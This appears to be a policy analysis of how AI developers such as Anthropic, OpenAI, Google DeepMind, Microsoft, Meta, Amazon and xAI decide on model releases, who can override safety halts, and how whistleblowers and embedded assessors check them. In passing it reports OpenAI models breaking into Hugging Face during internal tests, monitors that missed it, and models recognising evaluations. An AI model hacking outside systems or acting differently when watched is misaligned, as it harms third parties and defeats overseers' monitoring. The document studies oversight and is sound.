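| Security against theft by foreign states | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Outside review | Expert input, often optional | Required for some heavily redacted reports, or if the LTBT asks |
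| Who approves changes to the policy | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Board, after consulting the LTBT |

Anthropic now informs the board and the trust later than it used to. It also issues Risk Reports on a schedule, so it can release a model between two reports. If the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company has to publish an analysis of its risks, and the RSO still has to approve relevant releases. But the requirement to inform the board covers only Risk Reports. The trust is entitled to regular briefings, which may not come before a given launch.

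However, the trust has gained its first real veto. If Anthropic wants to argue that Heron is dangerous but adds little to a risk that other companies have already created, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. An unfinished review would then block Heron, which it would not do under the ordinary procedure.

The two executives could avoid needing anyone's approval by concluding that Heron's risk is low in absolute terms. Anthropic also doesn't specify who judges whether the argument about competitors plays a "major role". The rule therefore gives an executive in a hurry some reason to find that Heron is safe, when it would be more honest to argue that it is no worse than its competitors.

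Outside review usually won't delay a launch. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a researcher would need to judge the risk, or if the LTBT requests one. The LTBT approves the choice of reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their comments on Heron could appear five weeks after the executives approved it. Anthropic has said that it may later require the review to come first.

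In the policy's recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that once models can automate AI research, a developer will probably need controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around its rules. The recommendation concerns misuse of a model rather than early release, but it shows that Anthropic thinks safeguards may have to restrain its own chief executive. Anthropic has not promised to follow the recommendation unilaterally.

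### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. It has five classes of common stock, of which only one is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before the sale, divides the votes like this:

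| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and other investors | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

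The trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Chief executive Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board.

The prospectus is much less clear on who decides whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker couldn't find a plain answer in it, and Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told him he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The scaling policy names the chief executive and the RSO as the decision-makers. But that policy, which also sets out when Anthropic must hold back a model, is voluntary, and the board can amend it. The share structure, which determines who picks the directors, is harder to change because several parties must agree.

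### Whether a trust that picks directors can save one halt

Suppose Heron's RSO wants four more weeks, the chief executive disagrees, and the RSO gives in. The trustees learn of this in a briefing and are alarmed. They have no general power to order a delay, so they have to work through the directors. The four directors they appointed could vote to stop the launch, but if the other three backed the chief executive, a single dissent among the four would let it go ahead. If each of the four had an 80% chance of supporting the halt and decided independently, the halt would pass only about 41% of the time. Real directors talk to each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

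The trustees could also replace a director who refused, but that takes time, because they have to agree among themselves, find someone willing and brief the replacement. Nothing in the policy stops the launch in the meantime. So although the threat of removal is powerful over months, it is poorly suited to decisions made within days.

The trust can do more about the slower ways a halt can fail. Since the board must approve changes to the policy, four directors who held firm could refuse to weaken a threshold. They could also insist that the company restore the old rule and send them each decision before a launch. The greater chance of a reversal would also deter some overrides. There is no public sign that the board has turned down an amendment, though a rejected proposal would probably never become public.

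The arrangement depends heavily on who the trustees are. Frazier called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped to choose the first of them. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the original five included the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US government, and the head of the charity Evidence Action. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and has rare experience of making unpopular decisions independently. However, a central bank sets interest rates itself, while the trustees' main power is to choose directors, who oversee the executives running the company.

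Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. He also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to get their chief executive back, whereas Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote. They might not use it to favor caution, particularly if they thought the trustees were wrecking the company.

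The law gives directors a fair amount of room to protect a halt. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people it affects. A commenter on the 2023 post about the trust argued that the board could dismiss the chief executive and win in court, even if it expected this to destroy much of the company's shareholder value, so long as it followed a reasonable process. But balancing also allows directors to weigh the cost of a delay, which OpenAI's directors have promised not to do in safety decisions.

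### What the listing does to the cost of delay

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

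A 1% fall in the shares from the offer price reduces Anthropic's market value by $15 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company, so the same fall would reduce the value of his stake by about $300 million. Investors can now react within minutes to news of a four-week model delay, which before the listing would have shown up gradually in sales figures and private valuations.

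Anthropic also has large sales at stake. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If holding back a new model cost the company 5% of that, a figure invented for illustration, the delay would cost about $65 million a week. The chief executive in the earlier model would accept a halt costing up to $75 million, and so would wait about eight days.

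*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure in Anthropic's prospectus, and Mowshowitz estimates the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. For scale, the leases alone would come to about $800 million a week if spread evenly over ten years. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it pauses training, and a pause would leave some of the chips it is paying for with less valuable work to do.

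The listing also protects the chief executive from some of this pressure. Angry shareholders can sell, but they can't outvote the founders, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chose most of the directors who could dismiss Amodei. Anthropic could also survive a halt of a few months, since by Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion before the sale. Even so, he thinks it has played down to investors how much it would be willing to give up for safety. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, apart from letting in outside evaluators.

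Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These warnings should make it harder for a shareholder to sue over a costly safety decision. One of them is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In 2023 Anthropic said it would have to pause in that situation, but the prospectus describes it as a risk of accidents, regulation and damage to the company's reputation.

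A halt would probably be most expensive when models can automate AI research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this automation the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The policy's commitments to delay also begin to apply at this point. Anthropic has already reworded the threshold twice, in April and July 2026. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the overall pace of progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the actual pace, not AI's contribution to it. If human-led progress slowed to a third of its old rate and AI tools made up the difference, the company would not count this test as met, because the overall pace would be unchanged. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend doesn't suggest a runaway one, which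 is sensible. But it admits that the threshold is hard to define precisely, and the executives who would have to stop there also propose its wording.

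## Safety councils at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic publish who makes the final decision on a model. Of five other large developers, only Microsoft and Meta do so with any precision. Amazon leaves the decision to its "senior leadership" and Google DeepMind to an unnamed "governance function", while xAI doesn't identify anyone.

The table covers the frameworks that appear to be in force. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with a newer OpenAI document, was published in February. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* followed in April, and xAI's current version (2026) took effect on June 30. Amazon published its framework around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and doesn't seem to have replaced it.

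| | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers, not named | Internal assessors, not named | Research or product teams, and other specialists "as needed" | Senior leadership; reports also go to the model team's senior vice president, the chief security officer and legal counsel | Not named |
| Who decides | "the appropriate governance function" | "The Executive Officers (or their delegates)" | "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" | "Amazon's senior leadership" | **No one named**: risks "are determined to be acceptable" |
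| Who appoints the reviewers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who can reverse the decision | Not stated | Not stated; the board has oversight | Not stated; the board oversees compliance | Not stated | Not stated |
| Must the company record or publish a disagreement? | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule |
| Who changes the framework | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes | The Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | Not stated | Not stated |

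Someone may still hold these powers despite the gaps. Alphabet's directors, for example, could presumably stop a Google model, since a board can give orders to the executives it appoints. But none of the five companies has promised that its directors will hear of an objection before a launch.

Vagueness also protects a company from criticism. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the reviewers recommend that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They would find it hard to make the same recommendation to xAI, because it hasn't named a comparable committee.

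### What approval means at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the main AI research division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) gave three examples of bodies that would approve its plans when a model neared a dangerous level of ability: its own AGI Safety Council, its own Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

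Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mentions none of them. It adds a one-paragraph section on governance, in which the company calls its structure "well-established and comprehensive" and refers to "escalation procedures" without describing them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, calls the update an improvement overall but describes the governance section as "thin".

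Google's *Progress Report* (2026), from February, adds that the Launch Review forum "approves model releases" at Google DeepMind. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, advises on long-term questions, including priorities for technical safety and security. The council doesn't rule on individual launches, but it gives some of Alphabet's directors a place to hear about AI risks, which could make them quicker to question a launch that worried them.

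Google hasn't explained how the forum relates to the older councils. If the forum is the "governance function" in the framework, it has more power on paper than OpenAI's advisory group. Google DeepMind promises not to release a model that has crossed a threshold until this function finds the residual risk acceptable, so an unfinished review holds up the launch. Suppose Heron's reviewers want four more weeks to improve its monitoring. OpenAI's rules would let the chief executive launch on Tuesday anyway, while Google DeepMind's would require the function's approval first.

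How much protection the forum provides depends on who belongs to it and whether a more senior executive can overrule it, and Google has disclosed neither. A forum of safety specialists with the final word could veto a launch, but if the executive in charge of the launch also ran the forum, its approval would be an ordinary management decision.

The approval also doesn't cover every use of a model. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. If Heron crosses the one for cyberattacks, the company must show that its safeguards against misuse are adequate before releasing it to outsiders, but not before using it internally or training it further. At those earlier stages, it must still protect the model's weights. Google DeepMind requires approval for high-risk internal uses only when a model crosses a threshold for automating AI research or for evading human oversight.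 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release. A Google model with similar hacking skills might well cross the oversight threshold too, but if it didn't, the rules wouldn't require the forum's approval for that kind of test.

Updates to a model can also avoid a full review. Google DeepMind repeats its main assessment only if a new version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes the change could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. This sensibly spares minor fixes from lengthy testing, but it means someone has to judge how dangerous a new version is before the company decides whether to assess it fully.

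The company tries to catch problems early by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they conclude that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This could correct a threshold that was set too low or remove a useful warning.

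Even a careful forum has a lot of discretion. Like OpenAI's advisory group, it can consider the risk that competitors' models already pose. Google DeepMind also writes that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Reviewers could therefore approve a launch for partly commercial reasons without breaking the rules.

### Two Gemini launches

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published a safety report about three weeks later. In the meantime, users couldn't read the case for the model's safety. They also couldn't tell whether any of the councils had approved it, or whether Google thought an experimental release needed approval.

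Google may have finished its tests and been slow to write them up, so the delay doesn't show that it skipped them. But outsiders can't use a late report to catch mistakes before the launch.

Google handled the launch of Gemini 3 better in November 2025, publishing a report at the time on how it had tested the model against its thresholds and why it had found the model safe to release. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other independent evaluators. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind conceded that its estimates of the harm from weapons scenarios were "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

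Version 3.1 changed the rules to require the main assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside Google. Low-risk releases, such as giving the model to a few trusted testers, are exempt if the governance function accepts the risk. Calling a public release "experimental" shouldn't be enough to qualify. California's requirement to publish risk summaries now applies as well.

Outsiders can therefore see much more of the evidence than they could in early 2025, but little more of how the decision to deploy is made. Google wrote of Gemini 3 that "we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". It could have published the same sentence if two members of the Launch Review forum had wanted to delay the launch by a month and a senior manager had persuaded them not to.

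### Named executives at Microsoft and Meta

At Microsoft, staff send the executive officers responsible for AI governance a file on a model's abilities and safeguards, with a recommendation to release the model. Staff must argue in the recommendation that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the model can be released securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do.

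Microsoft describes only a recommendation in favour of release. A reviewer who thinks Heron should wait can presumably refuse to write it, which might stop the release because the officers would have nothing to approve. But the reviewer's manager could ask a more willing colleague to write it. The disagreement would then end before the file reached the officers, so their approval wouldn't count as an override.

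Under Microsoft's framework, if the company finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. Microsoft is still working out the criteria for two of the framework's five risk categories, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it isn't clear what would trigger a pause for those.

The framework also applies mainly to Microsoft's own models. It covers another developer's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to build the original. The early GPT-4 that Microsoft tested in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI would probably not have met that threshold. Microsoft has a broader process for such cases and says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that it has strengthened its reviews before release.

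An earlier version of Meta's framework referred only to "senior decision-makers". The version that Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) names two positions but is inconsistent about how they share the decision. One passage allows the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for a release.

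The difference wouldn't help a cautious director. Suppose the director wants to hold Heron back and the Chief AI Officer wants to launch. Under the first passage, the Chief AI Officer can approve the model alone, and under the second, the Chief AI Officer's approval decides the matter. The director also works under the Chief AI Officer, who decides what staff and computing power the safety work gets. Unlike Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Meta's director has no plausible claim to a veto.

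Meta promises that its reports on new models will give the reasons for releasing them and describe the internal process that recommended release. An honest description of that process might reveal that someone had objected, but Meta doesn't require the reports to include objections. Meta is also developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. These staff reports will go to Meta's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, even when an employee is reporting that the Chief AI Officer and the director wrongly approved a model.

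### Amazon and xAI

Amazon sends a report to senior leadership only when its tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. The report goes to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the plan for making the model safe, approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision". Amazon doesn't define "senior leadership", which could mean those three people, one of them, or the chief executive.

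Amazon doesn't specify whether all three must agree or the head of the model team can decide after hearing from the others. This matters because their incentives differ. The head of the model team wants to release the model, while the chief security officer has less to gain from an early launch and more to answer for if it goes wrong.

Amazon promises not to release a model with a dangerous ability until its safeguards can deal with that ability. It makes no similar promise to stop training.

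Under its published framework, xAI will proceed with a model only if the model's risks "are determined to be acceptable", but the framework doesn't name who decides this. Its governance section is a single paragraph about legal and compliance reviews. The framework assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers and watch for incidents, but it doesn't give them a say over releases.

The June text is less specific than the previous version in some ways. The previous version (xAI, 2025) made risk owners responsible for regular audits and let employees report breaches anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The June text drops both provisions, though it still lists "employee escalation" as a way to learn of incidents. It also drops the 1-in-20 limit on restricted questions described earlier and a rule that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under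 pressure. It refers instead to "risk tiers" that it doesn't set out.

The general rule is now stricter. The 2025 version allowed the release of a model whose expected benefits outweighed the risks found by a particular test. The new version allows development, release and use only if the risk is acceptable, with a margin for safety. But this rule is hard to enforce when outsiders don't know what the standard is or who applies it.

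xAI's record on disclosure gives little reason to fill in the gaps charitably. As Nolan (2025) reported, it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report, saying that it had run internal tests but giving no details. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety efforts, left in February 2026, along with several other senior people around that time, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, found no safety documentation with that model's release in July, just over a week after the new framework took effect.

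### When the developer belongs to a larger company

All five developers are now part of companies with other large businesses, which changes who might override a safety halt and how much the halt costs. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI unit is now called SpaceXAI.

The executive who approves a model may work several levels below the parent's chief executive. Meta's section on accountability, for example, gives no role to Mark Zuckerberg, but he could almost certainly influence a major launch. If he told the Chief AI Officer that a model had to ship by June, the file would show a normal approval by the right person. An override from above could be even harder to detect than one at OpenAI, where the chief executive is the official decision-maker.

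A parent company can also help, because safety staff who lose an argument inside the AI division may be able to take it to a legal or security chief who doesn't report to that division. Large companies often already have the internal auditors that governance researchers want AI developers to hire, and Microsoft subjects its framework to both independent internal audit and board oversight. But Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising and a cloud business, so a disputed cyber test might get only a few minutes of their time or never reach them.

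A company with other income can survive a halt more easily because it doesn't need the delayed product's sales to pay its staff or to reassure investors before its next funding round. That income doesn't necessarily make the halt cheaper, though. If delaying Heron loses $10 million a week in sales, a rich parent company loses the same amount. In the earlier override model, the chief executive would still accept a halt costing up to $75 million, or seven and a half weeks of lost sales.

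A parent that sells computing power, as Google, Microsoft and Amazon do, may also be able to rent out chips that a training halt leaves idle. If a halt costs $10 million a week and $4 million of that comes from idle chips, renting them all out at full value would cut the cost to $6 million, and the same executive would accept a halt of twelve and a half weeks. But a parent may have built its other products around the new model. If Heron's delay holds up a search engine, a phone and an office suite, and the cost rises to $25 million a week, the limit falls to three weeks. The heads of those products will also press for the launch.

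SpaceXAI seems to depend less on selling its models than most developers do. When SpaceX took over xAI, Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a successful rocket business rescuing a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue. By July, according to Park, more than 95% of revenue came from renting chips to Google and Anthropic. Delaying Grok 4.5 by a few weeks would have cost very little by comparison, and publishing a safety report would hardly have required a delay. The low cost of delay evidently wasn't enough to make the company publish its safety case on time.

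## How staff and outside assessors can challenge a decision

A chief executive who overrules a safety committee usually does it in private. Directors, regulators and the public hear about it only if an employee, or an outsider given access by the company, tells them. Most such employees and outsiders cannot delay a release themselves, so they have to persuade someone who can or make the matter public.

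### Raising a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's treatment of its internal critics became a political issue in 2024. Whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company had illegally issued restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked how employees could raise concerns about safety and cybersecurity. They also asked whether OpenAI itself provided whistleblower channels and forbade retaliation, as it required its suppliers to do.

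Later that year OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy. Staff can raise concerns with managers and other designated people or through an anonymous hotline, and the company promises not to retaliate. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, any employee can use these channels to report a breach of the framework or a concern about how OpenAI carries it out.

OpenAI's rules allow the chief executive to override the internal safety committee, so an engineer couldn't report an override as a breach of those rules. The engineer could still complain that the company was applying the rules badly, but the people judging the complaint would probably work for the chief executive.

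An engineer who wanted to challenge an override would first have to find out about it. OpenAI's staff may request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which they could compare with the company's decision. But they have to think to ask, and OpenAI doesn't promise an answer before the launch.

Staff concerns may change nothing even when they reach executives. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

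If this second-hand account is accurate, the warning reached the right people, but they put the launch schedule first. No committee had recommended a halt, so there was no recommendation to override. In October OpenAI replayed the attack through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay suggests that the two employees were worried about the right thing, but it doesn't prove that better monitoring in the spring would have caught the breach, because OpenAI built the monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

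### Following one complaint through Anthropic's policy

Anthropic described its reporting route in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An engineer might discover, for example, that the report on Heron's capabilities left out a test the policy required.

The engineer can notify the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), anonymously if they prefer. Anthropic promised to track and investigate every report, but it didn't name an investigator or set a deadline, so the RSO would presumably decide who investigates and how quickly. If the investigation confirms the complaint, the company must take corrective action in proportion to the problem and document it.

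The board hears later, through the RSO's regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends. If the RSO considers a missing test minor, the directors might hear about it only as part of a trend. The procedure does not require Heron's launch to wait for the investigation to finish.

The engineer's complaint might be that the RSO knew about the missing test and approved the model anyway. Anthropic promised a way to send complaints about the RSO to one or more directors. It made no similar promise for complaints about the chief executive, who approves models jointly with the RSO. A complaint about their joint decision also concerns the RSO's conduct, so it should qualify to go to the directors. But a complaint that the chief executive pressed the testers to drop the test would go to the RSO, whose independence from the chief executive is uncertain.

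Anthropic also promised to protect people who report problems from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises partly address the kind of complaint OpenAI faced in 2024.

The procedure covers breaches of the policy, so most disagreements about risk fall outside it. If the two executives read the complete file and accept a danger that the engineer thinks is unacceptable, they have followed the policy and the engineer has no violation to report. The engineer can still raise the objection with colleagues or resign.

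### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluator METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face attack independently. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said it fired the three because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company later described a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies, but gave no specifics and didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quoted the company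 as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

The three researchers gave different explanations for each dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, in conversation and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. In the joint letter, Korbak and colleagues add that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
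- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. According to the letter, he coordinated this with directors and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. They also deny leaking a story about Astra's design to The Information, and argue that the leak damaged their own work. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

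Constantin describes reports that OpenAI acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research.

The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. OpenAI could be right that the researchers broke a rule about handling information, and Korbak could be right that the conduct was part of his work. A company with models this good at hacking has strong reasons to control what information staff send outside it, and it can't check messages that delete themselves. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and using them isn't evidence of what the messages contained. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked, which would make an honest mistake easier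 to make.

OpenAI could clear up much of this by naming the rule each of them broke, though it may have legal or privacy reasons not to. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished safety work, enforced a sensible rule, or did both.

### Who will speak up next

The effect on other employees depends on more than who was right. Someone at OpenAI who finds a gap in the monitoring and wants to discuss it with METR needs to know what they may say. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal one month can get people fired the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to affirm publicly that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company. A stricter but clear rule might discourage open disagreement less than a lenient one that nobody understands.

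Wang also warned remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. No public evidence shows whether employees have become quieter, and such evidence would be hard to collect because unraised concerns leave no record. Employees had been willing to speak up before. The researchers note that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, which called for slower development of the most capable models, and nobody has reported that OpenAI punished them for it.

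The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, and in November it announced a new assessment by METR and a preliminary agreement on another. The fear about access has proved more accurate, because the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three people OpenAI had fired had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions. A letter from members of the minority party can't compel an answer, but an evasive reply could embarrass the company.

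### What California's whistleblower rules protect

California's Senate Bill 53 restricts retaliation against whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people.

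These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a covered role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

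Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who files one. Officers and directors receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, though a report that accuses an officer or director doesn't go to that person. This gives directors a legal right to hear about some complaints that an executive might otherwise have kept from them. But if Heron launched on Tuesday, the directors might not read about the danger until ten weeks later.

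In the OpenAI case, the law doesn't protect conversations with METR, which is neither a government authority nor a colleague, or with journalists. Korbak and Balesni would probably have qualified as covered employees, and Wang may have too, but to use these rules they would have to connect their dismissals to something they had told a permitted recipient. The law doesn't cover a salesperson who discovers the same danger, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of any law.

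An employee would find it hard to challenge an override under the law. An override breaks no rule at OpenAI, so the employee would have to rely on the danger itself, and a warning that "the monitoring needs four more weeks" may not describe a specific and substantial danger. Careless internal testing is also hard to challenge. OpenAI applies the risk process in its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released, and to internal use only in some cases where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. Someone complaining about an internal test would first have to show that the framework covered it.

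### Outsiders with a desk in the building

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst losses of control could happen while a company uses a model internally, as at Hugging Face. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and an evaluator can't see those just by testing the model. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

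When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. But Anthropic had prepared the report and chosen what to share. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company for weeks or months, is more likely to find something that nobody thought to show them.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order changes. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors with narrower tasks.

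| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
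| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from the largest reinforcement learning run | Independent reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | One report; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

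None of these arrangements, as announced, gives the assessor power to stop a release or a training run. OpenAI can also request a delay before its assessors publish. A delay is reasonable when a report describes an unfixed security flaw, but a long enough delay would mean the report came out after the launch it was about.

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing".

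OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, and he thought the company had chosen good assessors. But he agreed that it didn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, which would be better evidence of how serious the company is.

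The assessors' independence also varies. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, only computing power, equipment and office space, but OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire wasn't desperate to please OpenAI.

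### Could an assessor reveal an override?

Suppose an employee tells someone from Apollo that the SAG wanted to hold back the next model and that Altman overruled it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions.

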